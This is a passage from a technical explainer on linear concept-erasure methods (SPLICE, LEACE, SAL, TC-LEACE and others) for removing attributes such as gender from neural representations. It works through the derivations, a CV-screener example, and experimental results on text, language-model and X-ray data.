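If t does not covary with profession, then c is zero, t* equals t, and SPLICE is the same as LEACE. Since Cov(t, y) = sᵀΣ⁻¹q, this happens exactly when the concept and task directions are at right angles after whitening. LEACE then keeps the whole task covariance, and because it already makes the smallest change that achieves guardedness, SPLICE's second constraint does not require a larger one. If they are not at right angles after whitening, LEACE violates the second constraint, so the two projections differ. The general result is the same, with subspaces in place of directions.

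### When the concept and the task nearly coincide

SPLICE assumes that the whitened concept and task subspaces share only the zero vector. If they shared a nonzero vector, the first constraint would require mapping it to zero and the second would require leaving it unchanged. No matrix can do both, and UᵀV in the closed form would have no inverse.

For two binary labels, the assumption fails only when Cov(x,z) and Cov(x,y) are parallel, which can happen in two ways. A network might represent gender but contain no further information about profession. Profession can then be predicted only through gender, so there is nothing to protect. Or the network might represent profession and have no separate information about gender, in which case hiding gender from linear classifiers also hides profession. SPLICE cannot distinguish these cases, because the covariances it uses are parallel in both.

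With more categories, the assumption fails if some combination of the concept's columns equals a nonzero combination of the task's columns. The 28 professions in *Bias in Bios* give a task subspace of up to 27 dimensions, which is small compared with BERT's 768. The gender direction is therefore unlikely to lie exactly in that subspace, but it may still be close to it.

For a binary concept and a binary task, the formula for t* implies that SPLICE's mean squared change is LEACE's divided by 1 − ρ². Here ρ is the cosine of the angle between the whitened directions, which is also the correlation between the gender score and the profession score. SPLICE's change is about five times as large as LEACE's at ρ = 0.9 and about fifty times as large at ρ = 0.99. For a task with several categories, ρ is the cosine of the angle between the gender direction and the task subspace. Adding categories that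 enlarge this subspace can only bring it closer to the gender direction, so protecting more distinctions requires a larger change.

Samanta and colleagues proved a related bound for all linear maps. If the angle between two unit vectors has cosine ρ, any map that keeps one and deletes the other must stretch some vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1−ρ²). For the same reason, a small sampling error in either covariance can change the fitted projection a great deal when UᵀV is nearly singular.

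Another approach separates the concept from the task before erasing anything. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure the "interference" between two concepts by how much worse a probe predicts one of them after LEACE has erased the other. They then train a transformation of the representation to reduce this interference. Applying the transformation before existing erasure methods raised worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all combinations of task and concept label, by an average of 21.89 points at similar levels of leakage. However, the transformation is learned and has no closed-form guarantee like SPLICE's.

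### The running example

Every rank-one projection that achieves guardedness for the CV screener has the form [[0, a], [0, 1]]. It sends (1, 1) to (a, 1), so keeping the profession covariance requires a = 1, and SPLICE gives

P = [[0, 1], [0, 1]].

The corrected score gives the same result. The gender score is t = (2x₁ − x₂)/3, the profession score is (x₁ + x₂)/3, and c is ½, so the corrected score is t* = (x₁ − x₂)/2. Its covariance with gender is ½. SPLICE therefore subtracts x₁ − x₂ from the first coordinate, which leaves x₂ there.

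| Method | Output | Covariance with gender | Covariance with profession | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x₁, x₂) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Orthogonal compromise | both coordinates (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (½, ½) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| SAL | (0, x₂) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | (0, 0) | (½, 1) | 1.5 |
| SPLICE | (x₂, x₂) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |

The whitened directions have ρ = ½, so SPLICE's change should be 1.5/(1 − ¼) = 2, which matches the actual change. SAL changes the CVs just as much but loses all the profession covariance in the first coordinate. Before whitening, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45° apart, so Samanta and colleagues' bound requires a stretch of at least √2. SPLICE achieves this minimum by sending (0, 1) to (1, 1).

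With only two coordinates, the constraints fully determine the edit. Suppose the CVs had a third coordinate x₃ with variance 1, unrelated to both labels and to x₂, but with a covariance of ½ with x₁. Guardedness still excludes x₁ from the output, and the task constraint still requires the full x₂ in its place. The coefficient of x₃ is free, so SPLICE sets it to bring the replacement as close as possible to x₁. The replacement is x₂ + x₃/2, for a mean squared change of 1.75. LEACE has no constraint on either coefficient, so it uses x₂/2 + x₃/2, for a change of 1.25.

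In the two-dimensional example, SPLICE keeps the covariance with profession but loses some of the information about it. The best linear prediction of profession from the original CV, (x₁ + x₂)/3, has a correlation of 0.82 with the true label. On SPLICE's output, the same formula gives 2x₂/3. The average nurse and the average surgeon are as far apart on this score as before, but the scores within each profession are more spread out, so the correlation falls to 0.71.

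SAL and LEACE also give a correlation of 0.71 here, since all three methods' outputs contain only multiples of x₂. The methods differ in how strongly an existing classifier responds to x₂ afterwards. For example, the score x₁ + x₂ becomes x₂ after SAL, 1.5x₂ after LEACE and 2x₂ after SPLICE. A newly trained classifier could compensate for these differences by adjusting its weights.

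## When does SPLICE change a model's predictions?

SPLICE may lead to the same final predictions as SAL or LEACE. Holstege and colleagues proved that all projections with the same kernel lead to identical predictions when a linear classifier is retrained on the projected representations without regularisation. SAL, LEACE and SPLICE can share a kernel, and when they do, the choice among them affects predictions only if the classifier is regularised or is not retrained after the projection.

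### Why retraining cancels the choice of range

Let A and B be two projections with the same kernel. For any x, the difference Bx − x lies in the kernel of B, because B(Bx − x) = Bx − Bx = 0. It therefore lies in the kernel of A as well, which gives

A(Bx) = Ax.

By the same reasoning, B(Ax) = Bx. A linear map can therefore convert each projected dataset into the other, so both contain the same information.

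Any classifier trained on the first dataset has a score of the form wᵀAx + b. Since Ax = A(Bx), a classifier on the second dataset with weights Aᵀw and the same b gives the same score. Both datasets therefore allow the same set of scores. Training without regularisation finds the scores in this set with the lowest loss, and the range of the projection does not affect which scores those are.

In the running example, every permissible projection turns a CV into (ax₂, x₂). A classifier with weights (w₁, w₂) gives it the score

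(aw₁ + w₂)x₂.

For any a, we can choose weights that give the number in brackets any value. Least squares makes it ½, so the retrained classifier's score is x₂/2 after SAL, LEACE or SPLICE.

The result assumes that the loss has a minimum. Logistic loss has none when a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, because scaling up that classifier's weights always lowers the loss further. Perfect separation is common when representations have many dimensions and there are few labelled examples. Gradient descent then moves towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, and that margin does depend on the range. Stopping training early can also make the predictions depend on the range.

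### Retraining with a penalty

Regularisation usually means adding a penalty on large weights to the loss, to stop a classifier from fitting noise. The theorem does not apply to a regularised classifier, because two sets of weights that give the same scores can have different penalties. Regularisation is common; scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, applies it to logistic regression by default.

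Suppose that we retrain the CV screener by minimising the mean squared error plus λ(w₁² + w₂²). To obtain the score mx₂, the cheapest weights have a total square of m²/(1 + a²). SPLICE stores x₂ in both coordinates, so the classifier can spread the work over two small weights, whereas after SAL a single weight has to do all of it. The best value of m is

m = 1/(2 + λ/(1 + a²)).

The penalty weakens the classifier's response to x₂ least after SPLICE. With λ = 1, m is 0.40 for SPLICE, 0.36 for LEACE and 0.33 for SAL, compared with 0.50 without a penalty.

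The difference in scores is real, but SAL also reaches 0.40 if the penalty is set to λ = ½. A comparison of projections under regularisation is therefore only fair if the researcher tunes the penalty separately for each. With more dimensions, tuning can't always close the gap, because SPLICE also changes how strongly the penalty discourages the use of one direction relative to another. It keeps the representation large along the directions that covary with the task, so the model can use them with smaller weights and incur less of the penalty. That helps if the remaining directions mostly contain noise.

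### Keeping the old classifier

The other exception is a frozen last layer, whose weights cannot adjust to the projected representations. In a language model, this layer has a set of weights for every token in the vocabulary, so retraining it would take a lot of compute and could change much more than the behaviour one wants to correct.

With weights (1, 1), the screener's score was x₂ after SAL, 1.5x₂ after LEACE and 2x₂ after SPLICE. If it classifies everyone with a positive score as a nurse, it makes the same decisions in all three cases. The scale affects its confidence, and also its decisions when the threshold isn't zero. With a threshold of 1, x₂ must exceed 1 after SAL, but only ½ after SPLICE. Whether that improves accuracy depends on where the threshold should be.

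With more dimensions, the effect can be more than a change of scale. For example, the third coordinate from the previous section, x₃, covaries with x₁ but not with x₂ or either label. SAL replaces x₁ with zero, LEACE replaces it with x₂/2 + x₃/2, and SPLICE replaces it with x₂ + x₃/2. The table shows the resulting scores for two frozen classifiers, with each score's correlation with the true profession in brackets.

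| Frozen weights | Before erasure | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | x₁ + x₂ (0.82) | x₂ (0.71) | 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ (0.69) | 2x₂ + 0.5x₃ (0.70) |
| (0.4, 0.3, −0.2) | 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ − 0.2x₃ (0.84) | 0.3x₂ − 0.2x₃ (0.64) | 0.5x₂ (0.71) | 0.7x₂ (0.71) |

SAL does best with the first classifier, even though it keeps the least covariance with profession. SPLICE does slightly better than LEACE. Both use x₃ to stay close to the original x₁, but x₃ is only noise for this classifier.

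The second set of weights is the least-squares fit to the original CVs. It subtracts some of x₃ to cancel noise in x₁. SAL deletes x₁ but leaves the subtraction in place, so the subtracted x₃ now adds noise to the prediction. After LEACE or SPLICE, the first coordinate contains some x₃, which the subtraction cancels exactly.

### What preserved covariance is worth

Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when preserving the covariance with the task improves predictions. We can work out one special case using the formulas for a binary concept and a binary task, and the result is not encouraging for SPLICE.

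Suppose the frozen last layer is the least-squares classifier for the original representations, so its output is the profession score qᵀΣ⁻¹x, where q = Cov(x,y). LEACE and SPLICE both move x along Cov(x,z), by a distance that depends on the gender score and, for SPLICE, also on the profession score. After either edit, the classifier's output is a combination of the original gender and profession scores. Guardedness requires this output to have zero covariance with gender, and only one combination satisfies that, up to scale. The classifier therefore ranks all the CVs in the same order after either edit. Its scores are larger after SPLICE than after LEACE by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the gender and profession scores.

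LEACE's scores also have the right scale, in that they equal those of a least-squares classifier retrained after erasure. SPLICE keeps the average nurse and the average surgeon as far apart as before, although erasure has removed some of the information that justified such a large gap. In the three-coordinate example, the mean squared error is 0.50 after LEACE and 0.58 after SPLICE.

With a frozen layer, SPLICE can therefore have an advantage only under conditions that this case excludes. The layer might have been trained for another purpose, as in a language model, or with a different loss or a penalty. The task might also have more than two classes, in which case the scores for different professions could change by different amounts, and a different profession could score highest. Real networks often meet at least one of these conditions, so experiments are needed to determine whether SPLICE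 helps.

### Classification experiments

Holstege and colleagues tested the regularised case on two text datasets. In the first, *Bias in Bios*, the task was to predict professions from BERT's representations, and the concept was gender. In the second, the task was to detect toxic text, whatever its language, from the representations of E5, a network that turns text in many languages into vectors. For each dataset, they varied how strongly the concept was associated with the task, applied the projections to the last layer's representations, and retrained a linear classifier.

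They measured average accuracy and worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is useful here because average accuracy can hide the failures of a classifier that uses gender as a shortcut for profession. Such a classifier can do well on the many female nurses and male surgeons while failing on male nurses and female surgeons.

SPLICE did better than the other projections as the association became stronger. The differences between projections vanished after retraining without a penalty, as the theorem implies.

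It makes sense that the gap should widen as gender and profession become more strongly associated. In the earlier model with perpendicular directions for gender and profession, SAL keeps 60% of the length of the covariance with profession when 75% of the women are nurses and 75% of the men are surgeons, but only 22% when both shares are 90%. A penalised classifier then needs much larger weights to use what is left, whereas SPLICE preserves the full length.

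These results support using SPLICE when the last layer will be retrained with a penalty and the concept and task are closely associated. They are weaker evidence that SPLICE saves information that LEACE destroys, because once the kernel is fixed, both methods leave the same linear information available. The penalty determines how easily a classifier can use that information.

### Stereotypes and facts in language models

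The language model experiments kept the last layer frozen. Holstege and colleagues used prompts that mention a profession and lead the model to continue with a pronoun. Some words, such as "waitress", specify a person's gender, while others, such as "nurse", are only stereotypically associated with one. They wanted to stop the model from using the stereotype without changing how it uses factual gender. Here the stereotype is the concept z and the factual gender is the task label y.

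They then estimated how strongly the model's preference between male and female pronouns followed the stereotype and how strongly it followed the facts. They report exponentiated regression coefficients, so 1 means no relationship and values above 1 mean the model favours the matching pronoun. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, one of three Llama models tested.

| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | Factual gender |
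|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

All three projections remove the model's tendency to follow the stereotype and even reverse it slightly. The differences between 0.79, 0.80 and 0.85 give little reason to prefer one over the others.

The last column shows that SPLICE increased the model's use of factual gender from 15.71 to 24.27, although the purpose was to preserve it. LEACE's 12.14 is closer to the original value. LEACE is also closer before exponentiation, where the coefficients are 2.50 for LEACE, 3.19 for SPLICE and 2.75 for the original model. SPLICE's increase could suit someone who wants the model to rely on facts as much as possible, but not someone who wants a minimal correction.

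The increase may come partly from how the two effects are separated. Suppose that stereotype and fact are positively correlated across the prompts, and that a single regression estimates both coefficients. In the original model, the stereotype coefficient accounts for part of the covariance between pronoun preference and factual gender. SPLICE removes the covariance with the stereotype but leaves the covariance with factual gender unchanged. The factual coefficient now has to account for all of that covariance, so it rises. Because the two labels are correlated, a positive factual coefficient alone would imply a covariance with the stereotype, so the stereotype coefficient becomes slightly negative to cancel it. Both changes appear in the table.

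This explanation fails for Llama 3 8B (identified in the appendix as Llama 3.1 8B), whose factual coefficient fell from 19.02 to 13.43 after SPLICE. The coefficient should not have fallen if the output depended linearly on the edited representation and the projection and regression used the same prompts, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong for this model. The output may not be linear because Llama models rescale each representation by its length just before the last layer. If the projection comes before that step, it can change the scale in ways that the covariance constraint doesn't control. If the prompts differed, sampling error could also explain the drop, since a covariance estimated from one set of prompts will not be exactly preserved on another.

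SPLICE "exactly preserves" only the covariance between the representation and the label in the data used to fit the projection. Under this constraint, the factual coefficient rose 54% in one model and fell 29% in the other, so the Llama 2 7B result alone is not good evidence that SPLICE protects factual knowledge.

WinoBias is a test closer to ordinary language use. Each sentence contains two professions and a pronoun, and the model has to decide which profession the pronoun refers to. The pronoun's gender fits the stereotype of the correct profession in pro-stereotypical sentences and conflicts with it in anti-stereotypical ones, so a model that relies on stereotypes will do well on the first kind and badly on the second. SPLICE improved accuracy on the anti-stereotypical sentences more than the other projections did. Holstege and colleagues list WinoBias and *Bias in Bios* in their published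 abstract as the benchmarks on which SPLICE outperforms competing methods.

An edit that raises accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences helps only if accuracy on stereotypical ones doesn't fall by as much. A model that always chose the profession with the opposite stereotype would get every anti-stereotypical sentence right without understanding any of them. Accuracy across both kinds of sentence is therefore a better measure of whether an edit has helped, and the gap between the two accuracies shows how much of the stereotype remains.

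### Images and earlier layers

Holstege and colleagues also applied the projections directly to the pixels of images, where the effect is visible. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses. They chose smiling as the concept to remove and glasses as the attribute to preserve. SPLICE erased the signs of a smile and kept the glasses.

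Much of what the pictures show follows from the mathematics. SPLICE must preserve the difference between the average face with glasses and the average face without them, and LEACE must change that difference if smiling and wearing glasses overlap after whitening. The pictures illustrate these two constraints well, but they don't show that a classifier would work better on the edited images.

SPLICE's advantage did not carry over reliably when Holstege and colleagues applied it to the middle layers of a network. This may partly be because SPLICE guarantees only that the representations keep their covariance with the task. At the last layer, that preserves the average gap between classes in every output score. But a middle layer feeds into further nonlinear layers, whose outputs depend on the whole distribution of representations. Two classes can stay equally far apart on average while their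 individual members end up where the later layers rarely received inputs during training.

This problem may affect SPLICE more than LEACE, because SPLICE usually changes and stretches the representations more. Applying SPLICE at several layers could compound the stretching, as happened with LEACE. Belrose and colleagues' remedy of mixing in the SAL matrix would still hide the concept from linear classifiers, but it would lose some of the covariance with the task unless SAL already happened to preserve it.

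## What does linear erasure leave behind, and what does it damage?

When gender and profession are associated, linear guardedness leaves differences between male and female nurses unless it destroys all linear information about profession. The proof by He and colleagues shows where these differences come from.

### Why the concept remains within each task class

The law of total covariance splits the covariance between x and z into a part that arises within each profession and a part that comes from the differences between professions:

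Cov(x,z) = E[Cov(x,z | y)] + Cov(E[x | y], E[z | y]).

When y is binary, E[x | y] and E[z | y] take only two values each, so both are linear functions of y. Their slopes are Cov(x,y)/Var(y) and Cov(y,z)/Var(y), which gives

Cov(x,z) = E[Cov(x,z | y)] + Cov(x,y)·Cov(y,z)/Var(y).

The last term is the covariance with gender that would exist even if male and female nurses had the same average representation, because more of the nurses are women.

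The equation holds for any representation, including Px. If Px is linearly guarded, the left side is zero, so

E[Cov(Px,z | y)] = −Cov(Px,y)·Cov(y,z)/Var(y).

If the labels are associated and Px still covaries with the task, the right side is not zero. Px must then covary with gender within at least one profession, and a linear classifier can predict gender there better than a constant guess.

This argument holds however P was chosen. SAL and LEACE could avoid the conflict only by removing all the covariance with the task, and SPLICE never removes all of it.

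In the running example, suppose that three-quarters of the women are nurses, three-quarters of the men are surgeons, and gender shifts the average CV by the same amount in both professions. The covariances then determine the average of each group. SAL, LEACE and SPLICE all leave only multiples of x₂.

| Group | Share of CVs | Average x₂ | Average of (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 37.5% | 2/3 | 1 |
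| Male nurses | 12.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Female surgeons | 12.5% | −2 | −1 |
| Male surgeons | 37.5% | −2/3 | −1 |

Women and men both average zero on x₂, as guardedness requires. But among nurses, the men score much higher than the women, so anyone who knows that a CV belongs to a nurse can make a good guess at the person's gender from x₂.

The same pattern makes it harder to tell nurses from surgeons, because female nurses and male surgeons, who together make up three-quarters of the applicants, end up close together on x₂. If x₂ is normally distributed within each group, a screener that classifies every CV with a positive x₂ as a nurse recognises 99% of the male nurses but only 79% of the female ones. It also classifies 60% of women and 40% of men as nurses, so equal average scores don't guarantee equal classification rates.

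He and colleagues also show another possible cause besides an association between the labels. LEACE leaves some covariance with the concept inside a task class whenever the two classes' covariances with it are nonzero and point along different lines, because removing a single direction can't eliminate both covariances.

### Erasing within task classes instead

An alternative, Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), removes the covariance between the representation x and the concept z within each class of the task label y, but allows overall covariance to remain. It computes Cov(x,z | y) for each class, then applies LEACE's formula to the span of the resulting vectors. When both labels are binary, it removes at most two directions. Unlike SPLICE, TC-LEACE needs examples with both labels for fitting, but the fitted map is a single projection that works on new inputs without either label.

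The cost is linear guardedness over the whole population. With the within-class covariances at zero, the earlier equation becomes

Cov(Px,z) = Cov(Px,y)·Cov(y,z)/Var(y).

A linear classifier can therefore still predict gender, to the extent that it can predict profession and profession predicts gender.

In the running example, both professions have the within-class covariance (½, −½), and TC-LEACE replaces each coordinate with (x₁ + x₂)/2. This is the same orthogonal compromise that failed the test of linear guardedness when SPLICE was introduced. Its advantage, shown in the last column of the table, is that it preserves information about profession better than SPLICE does. Nurses average 1 and surgeons −1, whatever their gender, and the best linear prediction of profession keeps its original correlation of 0.82 with the true label, compared with 0.71 after SPLICE.

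The right target depends on what the task label means. If recipients of a hospital's data are allowed to know the diagnosis, there is little point in hiding what it already implies about treatment. But if the task label for a CV screener is a record of past hiring decisions, the association between label and gender may be the bias the employer wants to remove, and TC-LEACE would preserve it. The same choice arises in fair classification between demographic parity, which requires decisions to be independent of group, and equalised odds, which requires that independence only among people with the same true label.

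### Chest tubes and celebrity faces

He and colleagues tested the hospital case on 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the concept was the presence of a chest tube. A pneumothorax appeared in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without. The representations came from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays.

The researchers fitted each projection on one set of patients and tested it on others. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. To measure leakage, they trained classifiers called attackers to detect the tube from the projected representations.

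| AUROC on new patients | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

They report SPLICE's results only as differences from LEACE's. For retrained linear classifiers, the difference was at most 0.003 on new patients, and at most 0.009 when they fitted the projections on the same X-rays that they released. Such small differences are expected because the two methods share a kernel. In this test, preserving the covariance with the task recovered almost none of the accuracy that LEACE lost, whereas TC-LEACE recovered 76% of it.

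After LEACE, attackers could still predict the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, scoring 0.771. Two common checks would have missed this. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5, as the mathematics guarantees. Across all patients, the attackers scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, which might suggest that the representations reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

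Nearly three-quarters of LEACE's loss of accuracy came from comparisons between an X-ray with a tube and one without. Based on the reported figures, the AUROC for distinguishing a pneumothorax with a tube from an X-ray with neither fell from 0.949 to 0.614. These pairs correspond to the female nurses and male surgeons of the running example. Some of the original 0.949 probably came from using the tube as a shortcut, so not all of the drop is a loss of ability to recognize a pneumothorax. But TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE when neither X-ray had a tube (0.854 against 0.808), where the tube couldn't serve as a shortcut.

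Only 170 X-rays had a tube but no pneumothorax, which left about 100 for fitting one of TC-LEACE's two directions. This probably explains why the linear attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. With the projections fitted on the released X-rays themselves, the linear attacker reached 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnostic groups after LEACE, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. Estimation error therefore can't explain all the leakage that remained after LEACE.

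They also tested a method that subtracts from each X-ray the average difference associated with its tube label. For a binary concept this is the same edit as Oracle LEACE, and it made leakage worse. A neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944, and two other image models showed similar or larger increases. The average difference between patients with and without a tube is mostly a difference in diagnosis, so subtracting all of it moves an X-ray with a tube too far from others with the same diagnosis.

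The second test used four image models and 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept. Most pairs were only weakly associated, and LEACE did little damage to the task. But it also hid little of the concept. A neural network given the task label could still detect the concept with an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the model, and 91.5% to 97.3% of the original above-chance leakage remained.

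TC-LEACE helped mainly in the most strongly associated third of the pairs, where it removed about two-thirds of the loss from comparisons between concept groups. For weakly associated pairs it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence for TC-LEACE in a realistic setting comes from one pair of labels at one hospital, although the theory predicts the same pattern wherever the association is strong.

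### How nonlinear classifiers recover the concept

In the X-ray test, a linear classifier could not detect most of the remaining leakage. The gap between linear attackers and neural networks was even larger on CelebA. On new faces, linear attackers without the task label reached an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554 after LEACE, while neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903.

Two groups with equal means can still have very different distributions. In the running example, women and men both average zero on x₂, but the four groups lie along it in the order female surgeons, male surgeons, female nurses, male nurses, so the genders alternate. A classifier that predicts "woman" when x₂ is below −1.9 or between 0 and 1.9 is right about 69% of the time, without using anyone's profession. A small neural network can easily learn this rule, though no linear score can represent it.

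Real representations offer many more opportunities of this kind, because LEACE leaves 767 of the 768 dimensions.

This also explains why LEACE reduced the neural network's score for detecting pneumothorax in the X-ray test by only 0.021, compared with 0.176 for the linear classifier. The projection made both the diagnosis and the tube harder to read linearly, but a nonlinear classifier could still recover much of each. Linear erasure mainly affects linear classifiers, both in hiding the concept from them and in making them worse at other tasks.

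### Matching whole distributions

LEOPARD, the distribution-matching method from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learns an orthogonal projection by minimising the maximum mean discrepancy between groups. This quantity compares the average similarity of representations from the same group with that of representations from different groups. With a Gaussian kernel as the similarity measure, it is zero only if the groups' distributions are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep.

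On the biographies dataset, a neural network could predict gender from BERT's original representations with 99.4% accuracy. With 150 dimensions left, its accuracy fell to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% from always guessing the majority gender, but profession accuracy also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. With only 50 dimensions left, both accuracies were 54.1%. Hiding gender from a nonlinear classifier therefore reduced profession accuracy far more than hiding it from a linear one with LEACE, which had lowered it by about two percentage points on the same dataset.

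When LEOPARD erased dialect from representations of tweets, the accuracy of predicting dialect fell from 88.0% to 57.2%, and the accuracy of predicting sentiment fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two earlier methods that transform the representation with a neural network did better on both, at 53.7% and 73.9%. A linear projection may have to delete many dimensions to hide a concept that is encoded nonlinearly.

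The version of LEOPARD that starts with LEACE keeps the linear guarantee on the data used to fit it, but has no guarantee against nonlinear classifiers. Training reduces an estimate of the discrepancy, though not necessarily to zero, and the evidence for erasure is that particular probes failed to recover the concept.

### Small steps near natural representations

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, take a different approach. They suppose that the representations of natural inputs occupy a curved, lower-dimensional region of the space (a manifold), and that edits do less damage to other information if they stay within it. Their method trains a neural network to predict the concept and computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the representation would most affect the prediction. It then edits each representation as follows:

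1. Find the nearest neighbours among the original, unedited representations, and use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these neighbours vary most.
2. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies along those directions, giving more weight to the directions with more variation.
3. Reduce the representation's component along the result, moving it by no more than a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

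The method repeats these steps many times. Every eight rounds, it trains a new network on the edited representations, and this network may detect traces of the concept that the previous one missed. A variant called MANCE⁺⁺ begins by applying LEACE and a second projection that removes the largest differences between the two groups' covariance matrices.

Avitan and colleagues tested the method in 119 settings: three concepts in each of 13 language models, and 40 CelebA attributes, each tested under two limits on damage to other concepts. They report that adding it to INLP, LEACE or a nonlinear eraser consistently reduced what a nonlinear probe could recover, with little harm to other concepts. MANCE⁺⁺ also did better than the strongest previous nonlinear method under the same limits on damage.

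These tests are broad enough to make the average improvement fairly convincing, but MANCE has no formal guarantee of erasure. It may even lose LEACE's guarantee, since the later nonlinear edits could make the group means differ again. The edit also depends on each representation's neighbours, so no single matrix can reproduce it.

The conflict between overall and within-class erasure would remain even with a perfect nonlinear eraser. He et al. proved that when the task and concept labels are associated, a representation that is fully independent of the concept but keeps any information about the task must also contain information about the concept within task classes. This can also happen when the labels are independent. Suppose the task label y and the concept label z are independent coin flips, and the representation records only whether they match. The representation is independent of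 z, but anyone who also knows y can work out z exactly.

### When a probe points at the wrong feature

Erasure can also damage features unrelated to the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, criticise methods such as INLP that use a trained probe to decide what to remove. They consider a case that should be ideal for a probe, in which the representation stores gender and profession in separate coordinates and the gender coordinates alone are enough to predict gender without error.

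Even so, the probe may use profession. Probes trained on separable classes tend towards the boundary with the widest margin, the one farthest from the nearest examples. If profession also predicts gender correctly for those examples, giving profession some weight moves them further from the boundary. The probe's direction then lies partly along profession, although its accuracy doesn't improve.

INLP then deletes this slanted direction. The projection mixes gender into the profession coordinates, and later rounds can't separate the two. In the extreme case, where the probe relies only on profession, the first round damages profession and leaves gender untouched. Each further round that removes a new direction shrinks the representation, and enough rounds can reduce it to zero.

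In experiments on four datasets, including natural language inference and sentiment analysis, Kumar and colleagues found that INLP removed more of the task features as the task and concept labels became more strongly correlated, until the classifier was guessing at random. When the original classifier did not use the concept, the edited one either used it or was less accurate. These results undermine experiments that treat a drop in accuracy after INLP as evidence that a model relied on the concept.

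SAL, LEACE and SPLICE take their direction from Cov(x,z), an average over all the examples, so a few examples near a boundary have little influence and the argument about margins does not apply. These methods also need only one round. If gender and profession are independent in the data, and the network stores them along separate directions g and h, then Cov(x,z) is parallel to g and the profession feature survives.

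When the labels are correlated, however, covariance methods can cause the same harm for a different reason. In the earlier model, gender and profession have perpendicular directions g and h. Let u and v be the representation's coordinates along g and h, and let r be the correlation between the labels. The covariance of a score au + bv with gender is a + rb. Guardedness requires this to be zero, so a = −rb and every permissible score is a multiple of v − ru.

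Suppose the original classifier used only v, so it treated male and female nurses alike. With r = 0.5, any linearly guarded version of it must use v − u/2, which gives the average female nurse a score of ½ and the average male nurse 1½. The projection has made a fair classifier penalise women within each profession to give women and men the same score overall. SAL, LEACE and SPLICE all do this. TC-LEACE doesn't, because the within-class covariance in this model is parallel to g, so it leaves the classifier's use of v unchanged.

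Using a covariance method instead of a probe removes one source of error, but it cannot distinguish a feature that represents gender from one that merely correlates with it in the data. An employer whose screening model was already fair would do better not to edit it, which is a reason to measure how much a model relies on a concept before erasing it.

### What happens to the data used for fitting

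A proof by Johansson helps explain why projection tends to place the examples used to fit it close to others with the opposite label. After mean projection, both groups have exactly the same mean, m. Now set aside one example x from a group of n examples. The mean of the others in its group becomes

m + (m − x)/(n − 1),

which has moved away from x. The other group's mean is still m, so x is closer to the wrong group. A classifier that assigns each example to the group with the nearer mean will therefore misclassify every example that it has not seen, apart from any that lie exactly at m.

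Johansson found similar behaviour with INLP on reviews labelled as positive or negative. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a classifier on part of a dataset and tests it on the rest, gave accuracies far below chance. With word-count representations, accuracy fell to zero almost immediately. The effect was strongest when the representation had many more dimensions than there were examples, and it appeared even when the original data were random numbers unrelated to the labels. In that case, the projection had added information about the labels to the data.

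This can mislead anyone who evaluates erasure on the data used for fitting. Reversing the answers of a classifier with accuracy below 50% would recover the labels, even though such low accuracy might look like especially thorough erasure. Summary statistics can also mislead. In the same experiments, the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups kept falling while the individual examples became more informative about their labels. Statistical analyses that treat the projected examples as independent are also likely to be invalid.

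Fitting the projection on separate data avoids the problem. When a deployed CV screener processes new applicants, their data is already separate from the data used to fit the projection, but the developers could still get misleading results from their own tests.

### Estimation error on new data

Separate data bring a different limitation, because the group means that were equal on the fitting sample will not be exactly equal elsewhere. He and colleagues give a rough estimate of the remaining difference. After whitening, let δ be the true difference between the group means and δ + ξ its estimate from n examples. The projection removes the estimated direction completely, so what remains of δ is the same size as what remains of the error ξ. If p is the share of examples with the concept, each of the d coordinates of ξ has a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)). The squared length of the remaining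 difference is therefore about

(d − 1)/(np(1 − p)).

When the concept is strong enough to estimate well, this formula depends on the number of examples per dimension and how rare the concept is, not on its strength.

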